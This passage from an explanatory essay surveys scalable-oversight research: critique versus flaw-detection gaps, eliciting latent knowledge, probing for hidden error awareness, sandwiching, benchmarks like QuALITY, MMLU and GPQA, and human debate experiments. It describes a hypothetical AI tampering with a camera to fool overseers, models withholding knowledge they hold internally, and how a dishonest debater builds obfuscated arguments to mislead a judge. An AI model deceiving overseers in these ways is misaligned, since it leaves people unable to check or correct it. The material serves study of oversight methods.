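which is 75% for N = 2. A selector that picks the better answer with probability a has a win rate of ¼ + a/2, so guessing gives 50%. If the flaw score picks the better summary 80% of the time and critiques do so 70% of the time, their win rates are 65% and 60%. A small difference in win rate can thus hide a difference in accuracy twice as large. In practice the ceiling was a little below 75%, because labelers sometimes called two different answers equally good.

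The difference D − C, which the paper calls the CD gap, matters most for oversight. Suppose the model's flaw score identifies 80 of 100 flawed answers, but its critiques convince a judge that only 60 of those 80 are flawed. For the remaining 20, the judge has a warning but no convincing reason. Rejecting them means trusting the model's score without an explanation, which oversight is supposed to make unnecessary. Accepting them means that training will reward flaws the model had detected.

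A gap between detecting flaws and explaining them need not involve concealment. People can tell cats from dogs at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. For this kind of reason, Saunders and colleagues expected discrimination to be at least as good as critique on most tasks.

### Four tasks with automatic checkers

For summaries, the team had to rely on labelers to decide which answers were good, so they added four synthetic tasks for which a program could check every answer and critique. They chose tasks in which a critique is easier to check than the answer and adjusted the difficulty so that most models could succeed some of the time.

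| Task | What the model does | What a valid critique contains | CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds two 6-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| 3-SAT | Chooses true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
| Alphabetizing | Sorts a list of words | A missing or extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order | Negative |
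| RACE | Answers two multiple-choice questions about a passage from a school reading test | The question answered wrongly and its correct answer | Negative |

For example, if a model gets the sixth digit from the right wrong in 505579 + 900050, the critique should be that the correct digit is 4. The program can confirm this without checking any other digit.

The team first trained each model on 100,000 solved problems. They then had it answer more problems, and added to its training data 100,000 examples of judging those answers, half of which were wrong, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong ones. Each model therefore trained on its own mistakes, whereas all five models had trained on the same data for the summary task.

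A program that checks answers can also reduce the number of human demonstrations needed to train critics. In a small follow-up, *Bootstrapping models to critique chain-of-thought rationales for n-digit arithmetic problems*, Sherburn, Saunders and Gray gave GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) three example critiques and had it critique incorrect workings. For training, they kept only the critiques that led to the right answer, so the method depends on having that answer. On one-digit problems, it needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer human demonstrations than ordinary training.

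### Positive and negative gaps

Selecting answers by flaw score and selecting them by critique both beat taking a single answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. Selecting by flaw score worked better on summaries and 3-SAT, while selecting by critique worked better on addition, RACE and, according to an appendix, alphabetizing.

On summaries, the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them stayed about the same as models grew. On most of the synthetic tasks it may have moved in favor of critiques, but on RACE it moved the other way. OpenAI's announcement reported only the finding for summaries, that models seemed to detect some problems they "can't or don't articulate" and that the gap did not appear to shrink with size. The paper concluded that gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether developers could close them in general.

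Some of the negative gaps may come from how the team measured critique. A person or program checks every critique and throws out the false ones, while the flaw score gets no such check. In RACE, for example, suppose one answer sheet is entirely right, the other has one of its two questions wrong, and the critic guesses at random. If each question has four options, there are six possible critiques of a sheet, because a critique can propose any of the three other options for either question. The checker will reject every critique of the correct sheet and accept one in six critiques of the flawed one. When it accepts one, the selector keeps the correct sheet, and otherwise it picks at random. The guessing critic therefore selects the right sheet 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2 = 58% of the time, while a guessing discriminator selects it 50% of the time.

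Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would turn positive if the model had to judge its own critiques, but did not test this. They also pointed out that using a human checker is an advantage if people will check critiques in practice, since the measurement then reflects that use.

The same reasoning makes the positive gap on summaries harder to dismiss, because critiques did worse than the flaw score despite the extra help. Selection improved when the team showed labelers eight critiques of each answer instead of one, or only the critique with the highest helpfulness score out of eight. Neither change seemed to make critiques work as well as the flaw score.

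Yet a better flaw score does not prove that the model detected a particular error. Some labelers write weaker summaries than others, and the discriminator might recognize a labeler's style and lower its estimate without identifying any mistake. The summarizer learned by imitating these labelers, so its own outputs could carry similar signs. In that case there would be no unstated critique to elicit. The flaw score is also narrower than its name suggests, because the discriminator learned to predict whether labelers would complain, and the team then used labelers to measure the quality of its choices. If labelers overlooked a certain kind of error, the discriminator would learn to overlook it too, and their evaluations would not penalize it for doing so.

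Another test in the paper avoids some of these problems. The team took the pairs of honest and misleading summaries and checked which method more often picked the honest one. The same labeler wrote both summaries in a pair, so recognizing the author could not help, and the right choice did not depend on other labelers finding the flaw. The flaw score again did better, here against the helpfulness score of the model's best critique. The helpfulness score improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it seemed to level off below the flaw score. No person checked the critiques this time, though, and the helpfulness score may have favored nitpicks over serious objections. Misleading summaries may also have a recognizable style. The result supports a gap in this model on this task, but it doesn't show how much of the gap consists of specific flaws that the model could have named.

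The 3-SAT task provides stronger evidence in one respect, because a program checks every answer and no labeler's style is involved. But a model might still detect a statistical sign that some clause fails without working out which one.

The team also found that using critiques to pick the best of four answers worked consistently better than picking the best of two, but picking the best of eight may have been worse than picking the best of four, though the data were noisy. Selection by flaw score showed no such drop. If the drop was real, one explanation is that a larger set is more likely to include a bad answer whose flaw the critic fails to name, and selection by critique will favor that answer.

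### Knowledge that no label brings out

Even if the flaw score is better, developers might lose something by training on it and ignoring critiques. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Labelers will mark vulnerable code as safe, so a discriminator trained on their labels will too. A critic might still point out the vulnerability, and people could then confirm it. Critique could therefore work better than discrimination on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. The argument requires a critic that goes beyond what labelers would have written, and the critic in this experiment was unlikely to do that.

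Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had described a more general version of this problem six months earlier in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce the same video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts.

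The obvious method is to add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation, and to train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers match whenever the person would be right, so the training doesn't favor the direct translator. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes. Only the direct translator reports the problem with the plan that tampers with the camera.

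A critic trained to imitate labelers faces the same ambiguity. If labelers always miss a kind of flaw, a model that writes only what a labeler would write fits the training data perfectly. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that they had no way to reveal problems a model cannot put into words, and that this may be a core difficulty of alignment.

However, their gap measures only part of that difficulty, because the discriminator also learned from labelers. If the model represented a flaw internally but neither its flaw score nor its critiques reflected it, D and C would be equal and the gap would be zero. Closing the gap would show that a model can explain the flaws its flaw score reveals, but it would not solve the problem posed by the guarded diamond.

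### What later measurements found

Later studies found correct verdicts paired with poor explanations, and wrong verdicts paired with good ones. Tang and colleagues had people review critiques from an earlier benchmark, each of which included a verdict on whether a solution was correct. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but about a third of those right verdicts came with a low-quality critique. Another 14.6% of all cases combined a good critique with a wrong verdict. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether three models could find a faulty step in a chain of reasoning. The models detected that there was a fault more often than they located it, even when an answer within two steps of the fault counted as correct.

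On other tasks, models had less trouble locating a flaw than deciding whether there was one. When the models in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) flagged an error in an answer based on documents, in 94.0% to 98.5% of cases they cited a passage that the researchers had altered. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. The most common failure was to report an error in both, but on one dataset the models still cited the erroneous sentence in an average of 70% of these failed pairs. Saunders and colleagues saw a similar pattern on RACE, where models were better at criticizing an answer than at knowing when it needed criticism. Such a model would help a judge who can check the cited sentence, but it would also raise many false alarms.

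Other researchers have used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning was correct. Its AUROC was 0.95, so it would score a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 95% of the time. A classifier that had only the written text had an AUROC of 0.59. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong and 4.87 when they were right, so a reader could have learned almost nothing from these ratings about whether the reasoning was correct.

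A probe learns from correct labels that the model never received, so it may find a pattern that the model does not use. Its success is therefore not enough to show that the model is withholding knowledge. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the errors, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Goel and colleagues inserted wrong results into the early steps of arithmetic problems and tested small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes detected the inserted errors almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98) but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

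In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found evidence that some models use information they don't state. They inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the mistake through their written reasoning and then gave the correct final answer. They openly corrected the mistake in under 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another developer, openly corrected it in 42.7%, so reasoning models differ in how often they state the correction.

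These recoveries were much rarer when the mistakes were the models' own, so a model that catches planted errors may still overlook errors it makes itself. On the original problems, the smallest R1 model gave wrong reasoning and a right answer only 1.9% of the time, and wrong reasoning and a wrong answer 15.6% of the time.

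## Tasks whose answers the researchers know and the judge cannot easily check

To test an oversight method, researchers have to know the right answers. Suppose a company gives its staff a critic model to help them judge drug designs, and they become more confident in their verdicts. Unless someone knows which designs are sound, there is no way to tell whether the critic exposed the weak points or led the staff to drop reasonable doubts. A researcher who posts on LessWrong as juan v concludes that it is infeasible to study scalable oversight directly on the tasks people care about.

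Researchers choose tasks whose answers they know and hide the answers from the judge. Saunders and colleagues did this with planted flaws in summaries and with puzzles that a program could check. Exam questions with an answer key serve the same purpose and cover far more subjects.

### Cotra's proposal

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy proposed a general recipe for such experiments. Cotra started with the example of medical advice. GPT-3 had learned from a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, so it might be able to give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it had learned to continue whatever text a user typed, and it often wrote as a random internet user would. Cotra asked how people who know less about illness than GPT-3 had learned could get its best advice, and how they could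 tell that they had got it.

Cotra called a model narrowly superhuman if it had the potential to outdo some large group of people at a particular task. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice, where no program can supply an exact training signal. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than anyone alive, was not of interest because a win or a loss gives it that signal without people having to judge its moves.

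In sandwiching, the model is more capable at a task than one group of people and less capable than another. In Cotra's translation example, researchers first train a model with demonstrations and feedback from people fluent in both English and French. They then try to train an equally good translator with help from people fluent in only one of the languages, without drawing on the bilingual group's knowledge. She gave similar examples for programming, economics and physics.

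Cotra suggested helping the less capable group by training models to explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, splitting the problem among many people, and having models explain their answers in simpler language. She considered Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries an easier version of the same project, because labelers could still judge the results without help.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, Cotra agreed that she should have put more emphasis on keeping the experts' data out of training. Another reader worried that the problem would otherwise be too easy, because a developer could fine-tune GPT-3 on a collection of expert medical advice. Even with this rule, much of GPT-3's medical knowledge comes from text that experts wrote. Sandwiching therefore cannot show whether people could elicit something that a system had discovered and no expert knows.

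### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commented on a draft of the post. Yudkowsky was more positive than Cotra had expected, but he disliked treating the model as a black box. He wanted researchers to find the medical knowledge that GPT-3 plainly had inside it and make the model apply it, instead of adjusting the training signal until its answers about health improved. Cotra was interested in this too, but doubted that tools for inspecting a model's internals would still work when people did not understand the concepts it used.

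Yudkowsky also thought that sandwiching was a different project from getting GPT-3 to say what it knows about health. He saw sandwiching as the problem of how people can safely use a system that is better than they are at finding outputs that fool them. He thought researchers could test methods for doing this by having people who are hard to fool check whether the system had fooled people who are easier to fool. They would have to do so while the system was still too weak to fool the checkers, and without too many attempts, since a method might eventually pass by luck.

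Hubinger expected researchers who set out to make models useful to spend most of their time on engineering for one particular application. He preferred to tell them to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra replied that this goal would attract work on errors people can already notice, whereas she wanted researchers to look for cases where the model could do better than its overseers. Hubinger thought this was a good point but still feared a lot of useless product engineering.

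Other readers questioned whether anyone could solve the problem. One saw an 80% chance that no method would work across different subjects without major conceptual progress, but still expected failed attempts to be valuable. Cotra answered that nobody knew whether the problem was easy or very hard, because so few people had tried to solve it.

Another reader pointed out that the labelers and the experts may disagree because they have different values. If the labelers mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support access to it, a method that turns the labelers' judgments into the experts' is not correcting a mistake. Medical advice largely avoids this problem because people mostly agree about what makes it good.

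### What a test task needs

The researchers must have a source of correct answers that is independent of the judge and the model. The judges must do badly without help, so that there is room for improvement. The tasks must also have no shortcuts, such as an answer key on the web or a correct option that is always the longest.

The model has to be useful to the judges and still make mistakes. Suppose judges get 40% of the questions right alone and the model gets 60%. A judge who copies every answer from the model will score 60% without overseeing anything, so only a higher score suggests that judges are catching some of its errors. If the model is right 97% of the time, judges can beat it by at most 3 points. Under common statistical standards, a study would need about 350 judgments in each condition to detect an improvement from 60% to 70%, but about 1,500 to detect one from 97% to 98.5%.

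On a suitable task, ordinary training should also fall short because the oversight is inadequate. If a larger model trained the same way would do much better, the task may be testing the model's ability more than the quality of the oversight.

Researchers can put judges at a disadvantage by choosing people who lack the relevant knowledge, giving them too little time, or hiding part of the text. Choosing such people is the most natural method, but it requires a model that knows more than they do, and in 2021 few models did in any demanding field. Limits on time or text work with almost any judge, and people without those limits can supply the correct answers. A reader of Cotra's post suggested giving capable people too little time and withholding relevant facts from them.

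One proposal after Cotra's was to train a model to answer questions about long documents while each labeler saw only about 200 tokens. Suitable questions could be hard to choose, because oversight would be too easy if a single snippet contained the answer, and if the answer depended on several distant passages, the models of the time might not find it either.

### QuALITY: questions that defeat a hurried reader

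Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* to test how well models understood long texts. They screened their questions with a speed test, which identified questions that people answer correctly when they have time but incorrectly when they don't. These questions also made the dataset useful for research on oversight.

The dataset has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts. About three-quarters of the texts are stories, mostly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words.

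The team hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions with four answer options. Writers earned a bonus for questions that careful readers got right and most hurried readers got wrong.

In the speed test, five people answered each question. They read the question and the options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. After the text disappeared, they had 5 seconds to choose an answer.

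Other people read the whole text with no time limit and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. They also said whether each question had a single best answer. Three readers checked each question in the training set, and five checked each of the others. The team took the majority choice among the readers' and writer's answers as correct. It then dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 88% of the questions.

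A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers who answered it got it wrong, and half of the final questions were hard. One hard question asks how Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The correct answer is that she is sorry she reacted before watching all of it. One wrong option is that its glorification of the military upsets her. Someone who searched the article for "Chevrolet" might find her first reaction and miss her regret.

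To measure human accuracy, the team had three new people answer each of 367 questions without a time limit. Their majority answer was correct on 93.5% of all the questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The best model scored 55.4% overall and 46.7% on the hard questions. Simple word matching, which picks the option with the largest share of its words in the text, was correct only 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

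The label "hard" is rough because only five hurried readers tried each question. If all five were guessing, there would be about a 90% chance that most of them were wrong. But a question that 60% of hurried readers can answer also has a 32% chance of being labeled hard. New judges under the same time limit will therefore probably do somewhat better on the hard questions than the original readers did. An experiment has to measure how well its own judges do without help rather than rely on the label.

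This screening was expensive. Each question cost $9.10, including the cost of the rejected ones, or about $61,000 for the whole dataset.

### MMLU: exam questions and their answer keys

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a dataset of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing exams. The team designed MMLU to measure what models had learned from pretraining, but it also contains questions that most people lack the knowledge to answer.

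Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, against 25% for guessing. The team estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where it could and an educated guess elsewhere. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, so in 2020 it was already between the two groups, as sandwiching requires.

GPT-3's average score hid large differences between subjects. It got 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, where its answers would have been almost no help to a judge. Its confidence was also an unreliable sign of its accuracy, and the two averages could differ by up to 24 percentage points in a subject.

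Because the questions came from the web, judges with a search engine might find the answer key. Researchers can forbid searches, but then the judges lack a tool that real overseers would have.

Some answer keys are also wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions are unclear, some have no correct option or more than one, and some have the wrong option marked as correct.

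Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions. For one question, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. In college chemistry, software had sometimes turned part of a question into option A and dropped option D. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include, and many law questions assume US law without specifying it.

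Wrong keys make oversight look less effective than it is. Suppose a fraction e of the keys is wrong, each question has four options, and a judge who misses the true answer is equally likely to choose any of the other three. A judge whose true accuracy is a will agree with the key this often:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × (1 − a) / 3

The measured gain in accuracy is therefore the true gain multiplied by 1 − 4e/3, where e is the share of questions with a wrong answer key. If all the errors in MMLU were wrong keys, a true gain of 20 points would appear as about 18. In virology, where about 30% of the sampled questions had the wrong key, it would appear as about 12.

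Faulty answer keys do more damage if the model has memorized them. Gema and colleagues found that models' scores on faulty questions in professional law and formal logic were similar to or higher than their scores on sound ones, which they took as possible evidence of memorization. A model that had memorized a faulty key could lead the judge to a false answer, and the experiment would count this as successful oversight. Even when the key is right, a model that has memorized the answer may not give a sound explanation that the judge could check.

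### GPQA: questions that a search engine does not settle

Rein and colleagues (2023) designed GPQA with research on scalable oversight in mind. People who had or were pursuing PhDs wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field answered the questions and suggested improvements. Then skilled people from other fields tried to answer them, using anything on the web except AI assistants. They spent over 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, while the experts got 65%.

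This handicap is more realistic than a ban on searching, because the non-experts were capable, motivated and free to look things up, and still could not find or recognize the right answer.

The experts' 65% accuracy on GPQA casts some doubt on its answer key. They later recognized some of their answers as clear mistakes, and leaving those out raises their accuracy to 74%, but they still disagreed with the key in about a quarter of cases. The smaller GPQA Diamond set reduces this problem by keeping 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

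| | QuALITY | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge lacks | Time, or access to the text | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Source of the correct answers | People who read the whole text | Existing exams and textbooks | Specialists who wrote and checked the questions |
| Accuracy of disadvantaged people | Most were wrong on half of the questions | 34.5% | 34% |
| Accuracy of well-placed people | 93.5% | 89.8% (estimate) | 65% |
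| Best model in the original paper | 55.4% | 48.9% | 39% |

The harder a question is for non-experts, the fewer people can confirm its answer. QuALITY mostly avoids this problem because anyone can read the text in about an hour. GPQA has it, and so would a test built on questions at the edge of what experts know.

### Is a hurried reader like an outmatched judge?

A hurried reader and the overseer of a very capable system both have to decide whether to accept an answer they cannot fully check, given by a system that has examined more of the evidence than they have. Both can ask for reasons, look for inconsistencies, and focus their limited attention on the points most likely to be wrong.

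A hurried reader of a QuALITY story already has every concept needed to understand it, and may need only the right paragraph. The people who checked the dataset judged how much of the text each question required. Only 26.1% of their answers for hard questions said that a reader needed at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% for easy ones. An honest assistant could therefore settle many hard questions by quoting a page or less. Quoting the crucial step of a physicist's argument does not help much if the judge has never learned the mathematics it depends on.

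Judges who lack knowledge are a better model of that situation. But people already understand and teach the material that MMLU and GPQA test. A model can explain it with examples and analogies from textbooks, but it would have to invent explanations for an idea that no person has understood.

Cotra expected methods that work in sandwiching experiments to keep working when models become slightly more capable than the best experts. She reasoned that if the same tools helped groups of people with different abilities in several fields, there would be no particular reason for them to stop working at the top of the human range. This argument is plausible for small steps beyond that range.

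Yudkowsky warned that a successful experiment might depend on conditions that would not hold for a more capable system. The model might be too weak to understand human psychology in detail, the researchers might have optimized it only lightly, and the training and test questions might come from the same distribution. He wanted researchers to list such conditions whenever they reported a success. Light optimization is especially concerning in the QuALITY and MMLU experiments, because a model that has never trained on judges' verdicts has had no chance to learn which false answers judges accept.

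Cotra also suggested ways to test oversight once no human experts are better than the model. Her example was a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers could train one version with feedback from ordinary people and another with feedback from top analysts, giving both groups the same AI assistance. If the feedback depends mostly on the assistance rather than on expertise, the two versions should behave alike. Their agreement would not prove that either was right, since the same assistant could mislead both groups. Researchers could avoid that problem by comparing the versions with a model trained on which stocks rose over the following year, but this method works only for questions whose answers later become known.

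Sandwiching therefore shows that a method is weak more reliably than it shows that a method is strong. If a model can answer a question correctly but its help still doesn't lead a hurried reader to the right answer, there is little reason to trust the same kind of help on harder problems.

### How test tasks expire

A task stops being useful when the model no longer makes enough mistakes. *Intelligence Testing*, an interview with Bowman and Schiefer of Anthropic, begins with the observation that the best models were already doing so well on standard tests that there was little room to evaluate stronger ones. When this happens, capability researchers can no longer use the scores to separate the best models, and judges in oversight experiments can do well by agreeing with everything the model says.

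MMLU went from difficult to nearly solved in less than three years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, close to the estimate for experts. Some subjects stayed difficult for longer than others. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions, GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, scored 100% on logical fallacies and 93% on virology, but 76% on college chemistry and 63% on professional law. Researchers could still have used the law questions with that model, but not the questions on fallacies.

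In September 2024, less than a year after GPQA was released, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 had outscored the PhD-level experts OpenAI recruited to answer the Diamond questions. In November 2025 Google reported a score of 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model at that level no longer scores between non-experts and experts, but above the experts who are supposed to check it.

Writing harder questions is the obvious remedy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) from 2,500 questions in a wide range of academic subjects, accepting only questions that leading models had failed to answer. This guarantees that those models make mistakes, but not that they can give a judge useful information.

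Keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the submitted keys are wrong, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions but never match a wrong key. Out of 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones remain, so 21% of the final set has a wrong key. Expert review can remove some of these, but fewer reviewers can check the hardest questions. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

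Researchers can also keep the old questions and use a weaker AI model as the judge. They can always find a model that knows less than the one under test, or hide the text from the judge, and they can run thousands of trials cheaply. But a weak model may not be persuaded by the same things as a person. And if the stronger model has no incentive to mislead the judge, the experiment may show only that the judge does better when it relies on the stronger model.

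When a model can already answer a question correctly, researchers can tell it to argue for a wrong answer so that the judge still has errors to catch. The question then remains usable as long as the judge does not know the right answer. Such an experiment tests whether judges can resist arguments for an assigned wrong answer, which may differ from the mistakes a model makes when it is asked for the right one.

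## Arguments for opposing answers: the debate experiments on hard reading questions

In two studies in 2022, a group based mainly at New York University gave judges arguments for both a right and a wrong answer to hard questions from QuALITY. The researchers wanted to know whether debate, which Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018, would help a person with no time to read the text. People wrote the arguments in place of models, and the group hoped others would later use the arguments to train models.

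### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers. For each question, the team kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. A writer who had read the whole text argued for one of them in at most 500 characters and added one to three quotations. For each judge they convinced, writers earned a bonus of $0.10 if they had argued for the correct answer and $0.50 if they had argued for the wrong one, which is harder to defend.

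The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who earned most of their pay from bonuses for correct answers. They could study the question and both answers for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the full text and whatever help their condition provided, and another 30 seconds to choose. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the text. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and no judge saw the same question twice.

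| What the judge had for 90 seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 62.5–70.2% |
| Text and quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Text, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The ranges cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the team picked the wrong answer. In all three groups, judges did best with quotations and no arguments. Quotations and arguments together still beat the text alone by 1 to 5 points. The null result therefore applies only to the arguments, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Quotations selected by two opposing sides did help hurried readers.

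Judges may barely have read the arguments. They typically took 57 seconds when they had arguments and 54 seconds when they had only quotations, although two full-length arguments contain about 170 words, which most people need more than half a minute to read. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments, and another 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after being misled. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

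The judges also responded to superficial features. Each extra quotation in an argument made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every ten extra words added about 1 point.

### Adding counter-arguments

The two writers in this study never replied to each other, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need replies. Six months later, for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments.

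In one science fiction story, an alien ship carries off a group of people. The question was whether the ship's main concern is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. The argument for bounty hunters was that the ship has several masters and that bounty hunters typically want captives undamaged. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters and that, according to a quoted line, the masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

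The team chose its judges more carefully this time, keeping the 16 most accurate of the 32 freelancers in a pilot, and gave them five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds. The judges gave an answer after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In the control condition, they had the text and the quotations but no arguments.

Judges could also abstain, and at first the bonuses made this the better choice for anyone less than 60% sure. The team later raised this threshold to 75% because judges were more confident than it had expected. Some judges had said they disliked looking indecisive. The table shows the final judgments, and the last column is calculated from the others.

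| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations, 60% threshold | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Quotations and arguments, 60% threshold | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Quotations, 75% threshold | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Quotations and arguments, 75% threshold | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

The differences in accuracy between the conditions were not statistically significant. With the lower threshold, judges who had arguments were wrong somewhat more often than those who did not, and with the higher threshold the difference disappeared. With the lower threshold, judges who saw both opening arguments and counter-arguments were no more accurate after the counter-arguments than before.

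Poor writing does not explain this result. Members of the team rated a sample from four texts, and the arguments and counter-arguments on both sides received average scores above 7 out of 10. Nearly nine in ten counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they were meant to rebut. But the raters noticed that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Both answers to such a question can be partly right, so a debate may leave a fair-minded judge undecided.

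### Did the setup fail, or did debate?

The judges in both studies could search the text themselves. A quotation that led them to the right page may have been all they needed. If so, a paragraph of argument took extra time to read and gave them another chance to be misled. The control condition already contained much of what a debate provides, since it included quotations chosen by both sides.

The exchanges were also very short. Nobody could reply to a counter-argument, so a writer who made a false claim in one never had to defend it. The 2018 proposal, by contrast, relied on opponents to expose lies.

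Parrish and colleagues reasonably wrote after the first study that their result was not strong evidence against debate in general. To count against the method, an experiment would need skilled debaters, a judge who depended on them, and enough room for each side to answer the other. The finding that good quotations are worth more than the arguments around them is harder to attribute to the setup, because it recurred in later work with a very different design.

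### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

There was already reason to doubt that longer debates, the obvious remedy for unanswered lies, would be enough. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people about tricky physics questions. They had found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater made an ambiguous statement and later changed its meaning, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

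An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a small number of errors, where both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows where the errors are. For example, mathematicians can prove that some numbers hundreds of digits long are not prime, even though nobody can factor them. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime because it has no factors between 1 and some value X, and none between X and the number itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. Dividing the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every small range contains no factors.

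Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. The debate repeatedly halves the argument and continues with the half the honest debater distrusts, so after ten choices the judge has a single step to check. If the honest debater is guessing, the chance of reaching the flawed step is 1 in 1,024. If the debate ends on any other step, the judge checks a true statement and finds no error. A longer debate would let the dishonest debater use a longer argument, in which the error would be even harder to find.

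The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. If a correct argument has 100 necessary steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge can be only 37% sure of the conclusion, assuming the doubts are independent. The dishonest debater can point this out and claim that there must be an error somewhere, and the judge can hardly tell this argument from a long one that does contain an error.

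Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that the factoring example might not mislead a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find factors means little. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could build such arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, a dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false premises to support the false answer.

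Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that length is hard to avoid because a model may be able to follow a short computation that would be far too long to write out in steps a person could judge.

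The studies by Parrish and colleagues could not test the obfuscated arguments problem, because a 500-character argument has little room to hide an error. Their null results are a separate difficulty, and solving one would not solve the other.

### Judges who could not open the book

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used QuALITY questions again but hid the story from the judge. The judge saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. All the texts were science fiction stories, so general knowledge was of little use. Nearly all judges began by giving each answer a probability close to 50%.

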